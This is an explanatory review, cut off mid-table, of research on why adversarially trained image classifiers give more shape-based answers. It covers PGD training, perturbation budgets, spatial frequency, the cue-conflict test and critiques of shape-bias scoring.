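# Shape bias and low-frequency reliance in adversarially trained vision models

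## What are adversarial training, shape bias and spatial frequency?

An image classifier is a program that takes a grid of pixel values and returns a label, such as "cat" or "truck". Most research on shape bias uses convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which slide small learned filters across the image in many layers. Researchers usually train them on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 classes. They most often test ResNet-50, a CNN with 50 layers.

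In adversarial training, a classifier learns from images that an algorithm has altered, within a fixed size limit, to raise the classifier's error as much as possible. The resulting model is called robust, while a standard model learns from unaltered images. "Robust" here refers only to the kind of alteration used in training, and doesn't imply that the model handles fog or blur well. As an unintended side effect, robust models rely more on coarse image structure than standard models do, and more on object shape, as Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020) reported in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*. Researchers test for reliance on shape with images in which shape and texture disagree, and for reliance on coarse structure by splitting images into spatial frequencies.

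### Adversarial examples

Szegedy and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could change a network's prediction almost at will by altering an image too slightly for a person to see. They called the altered images adversarial examples. An algorithm computes the alteration from the network under attack rather than choosing it at random. Other networks often misclassify the same altered image, including networks with a different number of layers or different training images.

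*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) offers an explanation based on a simple model that multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If every value changes by a tiny amount ε, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative, each change increases the sum. The total increase is ε × m × n, where m is the average absolute value of the weights and n is the number of inputs.

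The small changes add up to a large one because there are so many inputs. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels, the usual size for ImageNet models, has 150,528 inputs (three colour values per pixel). If every weight has size 0.01 and ε is 1/255 of the brightness range, the smallest step an ordinary 8-bit image can record, the sum moves by about 5.9. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel, and would typically move it by about 0.015. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they are close enough to linear for the same method to work, and their one-step attack based on it fooled a range of networks.

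### Adversarial training

The natural response is to put such images into the training set with their correct labels. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this down as one problem nested inside another:

minimise over θ: the average over (x, y) of [ the maximum over δ, with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε, of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y its correct label, θ the network's weights and δ the perturbation added to the image. L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The inner maximisation is the attack, which looks for the allowed perturbation that increases the loss most. The outer minimisation is ordinary training, except that it lowers the loss on this worst-case version of each image instead of the original.

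No practical method solves the inner problem exactly for a deep network, because the loss has many separate peaks within the allowed region. Mądry and colleagues approximate the solution with projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes repeated small steps.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value, this tells the algorithm whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss.
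2. Move every value by a fixed amount α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region: any value that now lies further than ε from its original goes back to the limit.

Suppose pixel values run from 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. A value that began at 120 has reached 127 after earlier steps. The gradient is positive, so the next step moves the value to 129. That is 9 above where it began, more than ε allows, so the projection returns it to 128. After a set number of steps, the training algorithm uses the altered image as a normal training example to update the weights. The next batch needs a new attack because the network has changed.

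To test how good the approximation is, Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points in the allowed region for each of a handful of test images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. The researchers took this as evidence that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better, though the search could have missed an isolated peak in the loss.

Training on worst-case changes to images protects a network against adversarial images better than training on random noise. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their standard network misclassified 89.4% of adversarial images, and adversarial training cut that to 17.9%. Training with random changes of the same size to every pixel reduced it only to 86.2%.

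### What the perturbation budget means

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of a change. Two measures dominate.

- Under ℓ∞ ("ell-infinity"), the size of a perturbation is the largest change to any single pixel value. Every value may move by up to ε, all at once.
- Under ℓ2, the size is the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation: square every change, add up the squares and take the square root. The adversary has one total to spend and may spread it or concentrate it.

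ℓ2 and ℓ∞ budgets are not comparable. With pixel values between 0 and 1, an ℓ2 budget of 3 allows a change of about 0.008 to each of the 150,528 values in an ImageNet image, roughly two steps of an 8-bit scale. It also allows the adversary to turn three pixels from black to white and change nothing else. An ℓ∞ budget of 3 would impose no limit, because no value can change by more than 1. The PGD step also depends on the norm. The version above, which moves every value by the same amount, suits ℓ∞. For ℓ2, the algorithm usually steps along the gradient itself, so that influential pixels change more, and then shrinks the whole perturbation if its ℓ2 norm exceeds ε.

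### Spatial frequency

Spatial frequency is how rapidly brightness varies across an image. The Fourier transform measures this by expressing the image as a sum of wave patterns. Each pattern is a set of parallel light and dark stripes with its own orientation, strength and position, and its frequency is the number of light-dark cycles that fit across the image. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a pattern with two cycles can show little more than a dark body against a lighter background. Patterns close to 112 cycles, the most that a row of 224 pixels can hold, show single hairs and blades of grass. Sharp outlines need both low and high frequencies, because an abrupt edge is a sum of waves at many frequencies.

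Adding up all the patterns returns the original image, so an experimenter can delete some of them and see what remains. A low-pass filter keeps the low frequencies. *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Lopes and colleagues, 2019) builds one by transforming the image, setting every component outside a central low-frequency square to zero, and transforming back. Blurring is a gentler low-pass filter. Shrinking an image and enlarging it again also acts as a low-pass filter, which matters in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026). A high-pass filter keeps the high frequencies, leaving fine grain and thin contours on a nearly uniform grey.

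Most of the power in natural images (the squared strength of their patterns) is at low frequencies. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same surface, such as a wall or the sky, and so have similar brightness. Abrupt changes happen mainly at edges and in fine texture, and edges cover little of the picture. Wolff and colleagues also use the rule of thumb that power falls off as 1/f², where f is the frequency, so doubling the frequency cuts the power of each pattern to about a quarter. If a 224-pixel image followed this rule exactly, the patterns below 16 cycles would make up about 2% of all patterns and hold more than half of the power, excluding average brightness.

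Frequencies with little power can still be useful for classification, however. Yin and colleagues trained and tested ImageNet models on filtered pictures. When only the lowest frequencies were left, the pictures looked like blobs of colour, but accuracy still exceeded 30%. When only high frequencies were left, people could see almost nothing in the pictures, but accuracy reached 50%. Both low and high frequencies therefore carry information about the label, so a classifier's reliance on either can depend on how it was trained.

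### The cue-conflict test and the finding of texture bias

Researchers long assumed that CNNs recognise objects by assembling edges into parts and parts into whole shapes. The best-known challenge came from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*. They first tested silhouettes and line drawings, on which CNNs did much worse than people. But a network trained only on photographs might fail on drawings simply because they look unfamiliar, so the team wanted images with roughly natural statistics in which the shape matched one object and the texture another.

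They made these with style transfer, which gives one picture the surface statistics of another. They applied it to 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds, ten for each of 16 everyday classes such as bear, bottle and truck. The textures came from 48 images, three per class, showing animal skin or fur where the class has one and otherwise many objects of that class, such as rows of bottles. All four CNNs in the study classified every source image correctly, so their errors on the mixtures could not be due to a failure to recognise the original images.

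The standard example is an image with the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant, which people see as a cat. ResNet-50 gave "tabby cat" a probability of 71% on the original cat photograph, but its top prediction for the combined image was "Indian elephant", at 64%.

The full set has 1,280 images, five for each pairing of a shape class with a texture class. In 80 of them the two classes are the same, which leaves 1,200 images in which shape and texture conflict. Ten people saw each image for a fifth of a second, followed by a burst of visual noise to limit further processing, and then clicked on one of the 16 classes. The instructions did not mention shape or texture.

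Two scores come out of such a test:

- **Shape bias** is the number of shape answers divided by the number of shape answers plus texture answers. It ignores every image on which the answer matches neither.
- **Shape accuracy** is the number of shape answers divided by the number of all cue-conflict images.

If a model gives the shape class on 300 of the 1,200 images, the texture class on 500, and some third class on the remaining 400, its shape bias is 300 / (300 + 500) = 37.5% and its shape accuracy is 300 / 1,200 = 25%. In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019) trained a ResNet-50 that gave the shape class on 11.7% of images and the texture class on 48.4%. Its shape bias was 19.5%, which excludes the roughly 40% of images on which it gave neither class.

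People had a shape bias of 95.9%. The four CNNs scored far lower, with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. A separate group of people still showed a substantial shape bias even when Geirhos and colleagues told them to ignore shape and click on the texture.

The architecture does not seem to make texture bias inevitable. Geirhos and colleagues repainted all of ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that local texture no longer predicted the label, and a ResNet-50 trained on the result had a shape bias of 81%. Hermann and colleagues used milder methods, and raised a ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 62.2% by distorting colours, adding blur and noise, cropping the training images less tightly and training for longer. Both results suggest that texture bias comes mainly from the training images and how they are processed.

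The test is still standard, though Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, list serious faults in its images and scoring. The original finding is also in dispute. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, removed one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other, and concluded that CNNs depend mostly on local shape features.

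### Tests on damaged and altered images

ImageNet-C measures how well a model classifies images with common corruptions, which arise without an adversary. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, applied 15 types of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five levels of severity. These include noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital damage (such as low contrast and JPEG compression). Models are not supposed to train on these corruptions. The summary score, mean corruption error, divides a model's errors on each type by those of AlexNet, an early CNN, and averages the results, so lower is better. A standard ResNet-50 scores 76.7, compared with AlexNet's 100. The benchmark measures average performance on corruptions that don't depend on the model, whereas an adversarial attack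 searches for the worst case for a particular model. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, have since built a harder set for models trained on web-scale data. The best of those models match people on some of its distortions and far outperform them on others.

The model-vs-human set adds human answers to the same images. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) assembled 17 experiments. Five use a single manipulation each: sketches, edge drawings, silhouettes, cue-conflict images and pictures repainted in the style of a painting. The other twelve include noise, contrast, filtering and rotation, most at graded strengths. In a darkened laboratory, 90 people gave 85,120 answers, choosing among the same 16 classes after seeing each image for 200 milliseconds. They were right about 72% of the time on average, so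 there are many errors to compare.

Error consistency is the score for that comparison. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, introduced it to find out whether two observers get the same images right and wrong, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. The formula is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

If a person is right on 80% of images, a model is right on 70%, and their errors are unrelated, both will be right on 56% of images and both wrong on 6%, so we expect them to agree on 62%. If they actually agree on 81%, κ is (0.81 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.5. A κ of 0 means they agree as often as chance predicts, and 1 means they get exactly the same images wrong. Pairs of people average about 0.43 on the model-vs-human images, which is a more sensible target for a model than 1.

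The person and the model in the example can agree on at most 90% of images because their accuracies differ by ten points, which caps κ at 0.74 however alike they are otherwise. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) found that κ is also noisy, with a 95% confidence interval that spans about 0.2 even with 400 images. In their reanalysis, the gap between people and models remained, but many published differences between models were not statistically significant.

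## Do robust models choose shape over texture?

Robust models choose shape over texture much more often than standard models do, but less often than people do. Researchers have tested this by destroying one cue and measuring how far accuracy falls, and by using the cue-conflict test, in which an image's shape and texture indicate different classes.

### Images without texture or without shape

In *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang and Zhu (2019) fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained ResNet-18 on two smaller photo datasets, Caltech-256 and Tiny ImageNet. For each dataset, they trained one standard model and nine robust ones, which differed in the attack and budget used in training.

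Adversarial training lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and a less accurate classifier might respond differently to altered images regardless of which cues it uses. Zhang and Zhu therefore added an underfitted control, a network that was trained on unaltered images and was about as accurate as the robust models. On Caltech-256, it classified 69.0% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 83.3% for the standard model and between 65% and 79% for the robust models. Zhang and Zhu then tested each model on altered versions of only the photographs it had classified correctly.

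Zhang and Zhu repainted the photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings to destroy the original texture. On Caltech-256, the standard model recognised 16.8% of the repainted images and the underfitted control 9.8%, while the robust models recognised between 19.8% and 22.5%. The robust models' lead over the standard model was wider on Tiny ImageNet, where they scored between 15% and 21% and the standard model and the control both scored about 7%. Every model misclassified more than three quarters of the repainted images in both datasets.

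A second way to remove texture, saturation, produced much larger differences. It pushes each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 to 1, towards one end of the scale:

new value = ½ + ½ × sign(2v − 1) × |2v − 1|^(2/p)

Setting the saturation level p to 2 leaves an image unchanged. A pixel value of 0.6 becomes 0.83 at p = 8 and 0.998 at p = 1,024, where most soft shading has gone and the outlines remain. At p = 1,024, the standard model recognised 20.0% of the Caltech-256 images and the underfitted control 23.1%. The robust models' accuracy rose with the ℓ∞ budget, from 34.8% at 1/255 to 37.8% at 2/255, 45.5% at 4/255 and 51.9% at 8/255. Zhang and Zhu also lowered p to 0.25, which fades the picture towards grey. The robust models had no such advantage there, and all the models scored between 28% and 33%, so the robust models were not simply more tolerant of any change. However, saturation isn't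 a pure test of texture, because it also sharpens edges.

To destroy shape instead, Zhang and Zhu cut each photograph into a grid of patches and rearranged them at random, which breaks up the object but keeps the texture inside each patch. With a 4 × 4 grid on Caltech-256, the standard model recognised 51.5% of the images, while the robust model with the largest ℓ∞ budget recognised only 20.1%. The underfitted control scored 33.4%, so more than half of that gap also appears in a network that is merely less accurate. The Tiny ImageNet result is clearer because the control (23.6%) almost matched the standard model (24.9%), while the robust model scored only 16.1%.

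Zhang and Zhu also drew sensitivity maps, which mark the pixels where a small change would most affect the score for a class. The maps for robust models were sparse and followed the contours of objects, while those for standard models were noisy. Zhang and Zhu made another map for a network trained against an adversary that slightly bends the image instead of adding a limited change to each pixel value. This map looked much like a standard model's, so the shift towards contours may depend on the kind of change the adversary can make. They left further tests of this to future work.

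### Shape against texture

Accuracy on damaged images measures how well a model classifies when shape or texture is missing, but not which one determines its answer when both are present. In *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen ran the cue-conflict test on standard and robust versions of three CNNs. They trained the robust versions on ImageNet with an ℓ2 budget of 3, using seven PGD steps per image.

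With adversarial training, shape bias rose from 26.4% to 65.3% in AlexNet, from 25.1% to 65.6% in GoogLeNet and from 22.2% to 70.4% in ResNet-50. The final scores were within about five points of one another, even though the networks differ considerably in depth and design. Accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs fell by 17 to 26 points.

Chen and colleagues also repeated the patch-scrambling test, with a fairer choice of images. Zhang and Zhu had tested each model on the photographs that it classified correctly, so a weaker model may have faced an easier set. Chen and colleagues used only photographs that both versions of a network classified correctly, which left 27,343 for ResNet-50. They scrambled these in 2 × 2, 4 × 4 and 8 × 8 grids and averaged the results:

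| Network | Standard | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 34.6% | 16.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 49.7% | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 58.0% | 34.5% |

Greater dependence on the arrangement of the image would explain why robust models do worse here but mostly beat their standard counterparts when Chen and colleagues removed texture. The one exception was GoogLeNet, whose robust version recognised 12.5% of restyled photographs while the standard version recognised 13.7%. If robust models did worse here only because they are less confident in general, so that any damage causes errors, they would not do better when texture is removed.

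### Larger budgets, both norms and transformers

If adversarial training causes the shift toward shape, a larger perturbation budget should produce a larger shift. Geirhos and colleagues checked this in their 2021 model-vs-human study, which included five ResNet-50s adversarially trained to different degrees. They found a "perfect relationship" between shape bias and training strength. The robust models also had a higher shape bias than nearly all the others among the study's 52 models.

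All five came from one architecture and one norm, ℓ2. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (Gavrikov, Keuper and Keuper, 2023) tested three CNNs under both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms. It used publicly available ImageNet models with nine ℓ2 budgets from 0.01 to 5 and five ℓ∞ budgets from 0.5/255 to 8/255. It also tested XCiT, a family of vision transformers, which process an image as a set of patches and rely less on convolution.

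Their score is shape accuracy rather than shape bias:

| Model | Standard | Robust, ℓ2 budget 3 | Robust, ℓ∞ budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 19.6% | 44.3% | 42.3% |
| ResNet-50 | 17.4% | 44.0% | 43.1% |
| WideResNet-50-2 | 18.3% | 43.3% | 44.9% |
| XCiT-S12 | 25.6% | not tested | 46.8% |
| XCiT-M12 | not tested | not tested | 47.3% |
| XCiT-L12 | not tested | not tested | 48.8% |
| People | 77.6% | | |

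Gavrikov and colleagues found that shape accuracy in the CNNs increased consistently with the budget under both norms. To compare the norms, they paired budgets that left similar accuracy on ordinary photographs, such as 3 under ℓ2 and 4/255 under ℓ∞. For WideResNet-50-2, a ResNet-50 with wider layers, the paired cue-conflict scores were nearly the same, so the choice of norm seems to matter little for this test.

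There is less evidence for transformers. XCiT-S12 gained 21 points, but it is the only one of the three with a standard version for comparison. The results show that the effect extends beyond CNNs, but all three robust versions had the same budget, so it is unclear whether the effect grows with the budget as it does in CNNs. Size made little difference, as XCiT-L12 has about four times as many parameters as XCiT-S12 and scored two points higher.

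Adversarially trained models give more shape answers but classify ordinary images less accurately, and the loss grows with the perturbation budget used in training. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (Gavrikov and Keuper, 2024) compared 48 ResNet-50s that differed only in training. The model trained with the adversarial procedure but a budget of zero classified 75.8% of ImageNet's validation photographs correctly. Accuracy fell to 70.4% with an ℓ2 budget of 1, 62.8% with 3 and 56.1% with 5. Higher shape bias went with lower ImageNet accuracy across all 48 models, including those trained in other ways. One likely reason is that texture alone separates many ImageNet classes well, so a model that uses it less loses useful information.

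### Shape bias of 70% and shape accuracy of 44%

Chen and colleagues report a shape-bias score of 70.4% for their robust ResNet-50, while Gavrikov and colleagues report 44.0% for theirs. Both models were trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3. The scores aren't directly comparable because the two papers divide the number of shape answers by different totals.

Chen and colleagues' six networks each assigned between 669 and 877 of the 1,200 conflict images to their shape or texture class, and only those images counted towards shape bias. If 70.4% of those answers were shape answers, the networks chose shape for 471 to 617 images, or 39% to 51% of all 1,200. Gavrikov and colleagues' 44.0% falls inside that range.

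Their percentages also seem to include the 80 images whose shape and texture come from the same class. For example, 19.61% is 251 images out of 1,280, but no whole number of images out of 1,200 gives that score. If the ResNet-50s classify nearly all of those 80 correctly, their shape accuracy on the other 1,200, where shape and texture conflict, would be about 12% after standard training and 40% after adversarial training. The 12% is close to the 11.7% that Hermann and colleagues measured for their own standard ResNet-50.

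How human-like a robust model looks depends on the score used. The robust ResNet-50 is 26 points below people on shape bias and 34 points below them on shape accuracy. The gap is smaller for shape bias because that score leaves out images on which the model recognises neither object. In Chen and colleagues' test, every network failed to recognise either object on at least 27% of the images.

Smaller differences can come from the scoring procedure alone. Kim and colleagues, who have broader doubts about the cue-conflict test, measured a shape bias of 17.8% for a standard ResNet-50 when all of ImageNet's labels competed and 22.2% when only the labels belonging to the test's classes did. This difference is far too small to explain a rise from 22% to 70%, but it is a reason not to read much into a gap of a few points between studies.

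### Comparison with other training methods

Work from 2025 and 2026 has confirmed that adversarial training raises shape bias, and has compared it with other methods. *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) compares it with a training schedule modelled on the development of human vision. The adversarially trained model had a lower shape bias than the models trained on that schedule, and remained well below the human range. Like the baseline, it grouped images mainly by scene, whereas the models trained on the schedule grouped them by shape category.

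Kihara, Yasuki and Taki (2026), in *The Shape of Events*, make a broader comparison of 34-layer ResNets. They focus mainly on event cameras, which record only changes in brightness and so capture mostly edges. They trained one network partly to match the predictions of another that had learned from event-camera recordings. For comparison, they also trained a baseline, an adversarial model with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, one trained with random noise on half of its images, and one trained on equal numbers of restyled and ordinary images.

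| Training | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy | Mean accuracy under hue rotation | Mean transfer accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 21.2% | 73.9% | 61.8% | 73.5% |
| Adversarial | 57.2% | 66.0% | 50.6% | 71.7% |
| Restyled and ordinary images | 42.8% | 72.2% | 62.3% | 72.6% |
| Random noise | 25.8% | 74.4% | 62.6% | 72.7% |
| Event-camera teacher | 37.5% | 69.7% | 65.4% | 75.1% |

Adversarial training produced the highest shape bias of these methods, higher even than training on restyled images, which, as Kihara and colleagues point out, resemble the test images. (The 81% that Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues reported in 2018 came from a ResNet-50 trained on restyled images alone.) Random noise hardly changed the score, even though its standard deviation was about 25 steps on the 255-step brightness scale, roughly three times the largest change the adversary could make. The effect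 of adversarial training seems to depend more on finding the most harmful changes than on the size of the changes.

Kihara and colleagues' adversarially trained model had 66.0% accuracy on ImageNet, surprisingly higher than the 54.5% of the larger ResNet-50 that Gavrikov and Keuper tested at the same nominal budget. The attack used to train Kihara and colleagues' model may have been weaker in practice. The model's shape bias of 57.2% is therefore easier to compare with the other rows of the table than with Chen and colleagues' 70.4%.

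The adversarial model was also more sensitive to colour changes than the baseline. Hue rotation shifts every colour in an image by the same angle around the colour wheel, so that red might become green, but leaves objects' outlines in place. Averaged over ten angles, the adversarial model was 11.2 points less accurate than the baseline. It was already 7.9 points behind on unaltered photographs, so the colour change accounts for about 3 points of the gap. Removing colour lowered its accuracy by 16.5 points, compared with 11.5 for the baseline. Kihara and colleagues suggest that a model that relies less on fine texture may rely more on the remaining colour cues. However, they randomly varied the colours in the baseline's training images, among other distortions, and left this step out for the adversarial model, which may explain some of its sensitivity to colour. Although the adversarial model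 gave more shape answers, it was less accurate than the baseline at recognising objects from shape alone, in sketches and edge maps.

For the transfer test, Kihara and colleagues froze each network and trained only a new final layer on each of 19 other image collections. The adversarial model did worse than the baseline on 12 of them and averaged 1.8 points lower across all 19, but the differences were large in both directions. It scored 14.6 points higher than the baseline on CIFAR-100 and 10.8 points higher on CIFAR-10, whose 32 × 32 images contain little fine detail even after enlargement. It scored 9.1 points lower on a collection of textures, as one would expect of a model that makes less use of texture. It also scored 8.7 points lower on a collection of car models, where Kihara and colleagues expected fine differences in geometry to carry much of the information.

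## Does a higher shape score mean better use of shape?

A model can score higher on shape bias without recognising shapes better. The score compares shape answers with texture answers, so it also rises when the model gets worse at recognising texture. Adversarial training increases the number of shape answers on cue-conflict images, but it is much less clear that it improves shape recognition. Kim and colleagues found no such improvement when they measured shape and texture separately.

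### How the ratio can mislead

Kim and colleagues illustrate the problem with two imaginary models that both have a shape bias of 80%. The first gives the shape class on 8% of cue-conflict images and the texture class on 2%, so its shape bias is 8 / (8 + 2). The second gives the shape class on 80% and the texture class on 20%. The first model recognises neither object in 90% of the images, while the second always recognises one of them.

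The ratio can also rise while the number of shape answers stays the same. Suppose a model gives the shape class on 20% of images and the texture class on 60%. If further training cuts the texture answers to 5% and leaves the shape answers at 20%, its shape bias rises from 25% to 80%. Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) make the same objection in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* and argue for measuring shape recognition on its own.

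Kim and colleagues tested ResNets at numerical precisions from 32 bits down to 2. As precision decreased, accuracy on ordinary photographs fell and shape bias rose. Lower precision seems unlikely to have made the networks better at using shape.

Adversarial training is a better case because shape answers do increase. In the test by Chen and colleagues, the standard ResNet-50 gave the shape class on at most 16% of all the conflict images, and the robust one on at least 39%. Texture answers fell from at least 43% to at most 22%. The ratio therefore rose both because shape answers increased and because texture answers fell. Gavrikov and colleagues scored shape accuracy directly and also found a large rise.

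I don't think this settles the matter, though, as shape accuracy on conflict images isn't independent of texture either.

A model gives one answer per image, so if it relies less on texture, some images that used to get a texture answer can get a shape answer instead. Its shape score can therefore rise even if it is no better at recognizing shapes. Testing whether it has improved requires images in which no other cue conflicts with the shape.

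### Problems with the images and the labels

Kim and colleagues also object to how the cue-conflict images are made. Style transfer separates "content" from "style" using the internal features of another neural network, which may not match what people call shape and texture. They compared ImageNet models' per-class accuracy on the conflict images with their accuracy on purer shape images. Accuracy on the shape cue correlated with accuracy on edge drawings but not with accuracy on silhouettes. Accuracy on the texture cue also correlated with accuracy on the shape images, which suggests that the "texture" cue contains some contour information.

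The two cues are also unequal in strength. When Kim and colleagues asked 22 people to name both classes in conflict images, the participants got the shape right 78% of the time and the texture only 42%. In some images, one cue is much stronger than the other. For example, a keyboard covered in elephant skin is barely recognizable as a keyboard.

Burgert and colleagues add that the texture covers the background as well as the object, so texture cues take up more of the image than shape cues. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022), in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*, made the background texture less prominent, and shape bias rose in every model they tested. Burgert and colleagues also suspect that the human scores are inflated, because people answered by clicking on silhouette icons.

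These faults make the absolute score hard to interpret. They can't easily explain why standard and robust models differ, since both see the same images, but they could exaggerate the difference. If texture fills most of the picture, responding less to texture can raise a model's score a lot.

The objection about labels is that the usual scoring considers only the test's own classes. If a model's top three answers are "rabbit", "cat" and "dog", and the test includes cats and dogs but not rabbits, the scorer records "cat" even though the model's first choice was "rabbit". With all labels allowed, ImageNet-trained CNNs named the shape in 4% of conflict images and the texture in 21%, compared with 20% and 30% with restricted labels.

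Correcting this fault makes the effect of adversarial training look larger. When all 1,000 labels are allowed, the standard ResNet-50's shape bias drops by about four points, while that of the robust model with an ℓ2 budget of 3 rises from 68.8% to 86.2%. The higher figure may be based on fewer images, because allowing all the labels gives a model more ways to miss both the shape class and the texture class.

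### Separate scores for shape and texture

Kim and colleagues' replacement test, REFINED-BIAS, presents shape and texture in separate images. For a shape image, they isolate the object in a photograph, blur its surface and draw the remaining contours in white on black. For a texture image, they cut patches from inside the object, away from its outline, and rearrange them. The set has 6,000 images in 20 classes, ten for shape, such as hourglass and iPod, and ten for texture, such as strawberry and cheetah. People named 99% of the shapes and 87% of the textures correctly.

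The scoring uses the position of the correct class in the model's ranking of all the labels:

shape sensitivity = the average of 1 / (rank of the correct class) over the shape images

Texture sensitivity is the same average over the texture images. An image scores 1 if the correct answer ranks first, 0.5 if it ranks second and 0.01 if it ranks hundredth, so a near miss still counts. If three images have ranks of 1, 2 and 100, the sensitivity is 1.51 / 3 = 0.50. Shape preference is shape sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. It is still a ratio, but both sensitivities are given alongside it.

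Kim and colleagues compared 12 adversarially trained ResNet-50s with a standard one. On the cue-conflict test, the robust models' shape bias averaged 52%, compared with 22% for the standard model (p = 0.00005). On the new test, their shape preference averaged 50.2%, versus 49.8% (p = 0.49).

| ResNet-50 training | Shape bias (cue conflict) | Shape sensitivity | Texture sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
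| Standard | 22.2% | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.05 | 26.8% | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 0.1 | 32.0% | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 1 | 53.1% | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 3 | 68.8% | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, ℓ2 budget 5 | 73.8% | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ budget 8/255 | 73.6% | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Restyled and ordinary images | 36.6% | 0.73 | 0.51 |
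| Long training on blended and distorted images | 20.5% | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The last row is a real example of how shape bias, as a ratio, doesn't measure how well a model recognises shapes. That model recognises both shapes and textures far better than the standard one, yet its shape bias is slightly lower. The model with an ℓ2 budget of 5 has more than three times the standard model's shape bias but is worse than it at recognising both.

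Some of that loss probably reflects a general drop in accuracy. By Gavrikov and Keuper's figures, a ResNet-50 trained with an ℓ2 budget of 3 classifies about 17% fewer ordinary photographs correctly than one trained with a budget of zero. In the table, its shape and texture sensitivities are both about 12% to 13% below the standard model's. Its recognition of shape and texture seems to have declined roughly in line with its accuracy on ordinary photographs.

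BagNets provide some independent reason to trust the new shape score. These CNNs combine information only within small patches of an image, so they should do badly on whole contours. Their shape sensitivity is 0.05, 0.10 and 0.24 with patches of 9, 17 and 33 pixels respectively, while their texture sensitivity is between 0.72 and 0.80.

### Objections to the new test

The weakest part of Kim and colleagues' case is how they validated the test. They decided in advance which way each training method should move a model's preference, then counted agreement with those expectations as evidence that the test works. They expected adversarial training to cause no change because it protects against imperceptible alterations and isn't meant to improve the perception of shape or texture. But a training method can have unintended effects, and the question is whether this one does. If the finding of no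 change is used to validate the test, it can't also count as evidence that adversarial training leaves the preference unchanged.

The result also depends on which classes are tested. An hourglass has little distinctive texture, so any model that recognises hourglasses probably uses their shape already. Similarly, any model that recognises strawberries probably already uses their texture. A change in how a model weighs the two cues would be easier to detect in ambiguous classes such as cats, where outline and fur are both informative. Kim and colleagues left these classes out because they gave mixed results. When they did test them, the four methods they expected to increase shape preference no longer had a significant effect, while adversarial training now did (p = 0.006).

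Other tests also give conflicting results. Kim and colleagues applied two earlier alternatives to the same models. Adversarial training made no significant difference on Tartaglini and colleagues' test (p = 0.47), but a highly significant one on Burgert and colleagues' (p = 0.000002). A finding of "no change" therefore depends on the test, though the p-value doesn't show whether the significant change was towards shape.

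The new scores are also rather noisy. Shape sensitivity is 0.66 with an ℓ2 budget of 0.05 and 0.51 with a budget of 0.1, even though both budgets are tiny and the two models should be nearly alike. With only one model per budget and one standard model for comparison, differences between training runs could hide a modest effect, but they would be less likely to hide one as large as the cue-conflict scores suggest.

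The more basic difference is that REFINED-BIAS never puts shape and texture in the same image. It measures how well a model can use each cue alone, whereas the cue-conflict test measures which cue the model follows when the two conflict. Adversarial training could change which cue a model follows without improving its use of either, in which case both results would be correct.

### What standard models start from

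The usual account is that adversarial training moves a model from texture towards shape. That assumes standard models depend mainly on texture, which Burgert and colleagues dispute. They took 800 photographs from 16 everyday classes and weakened one cue at a time. Twenty people saw the images for 200 milliseconds each, and the models classified the same images. The table gives the share of its original accuracy that each kept:

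| Cue weakened | Method | Standard ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, modern training | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | Shuffle a 3 × 3 grid of patches | 83% | 94% | 97% |
| Local shape | Shuffle a 6 × 6 grid of patches | 28% | 62% | 76% |
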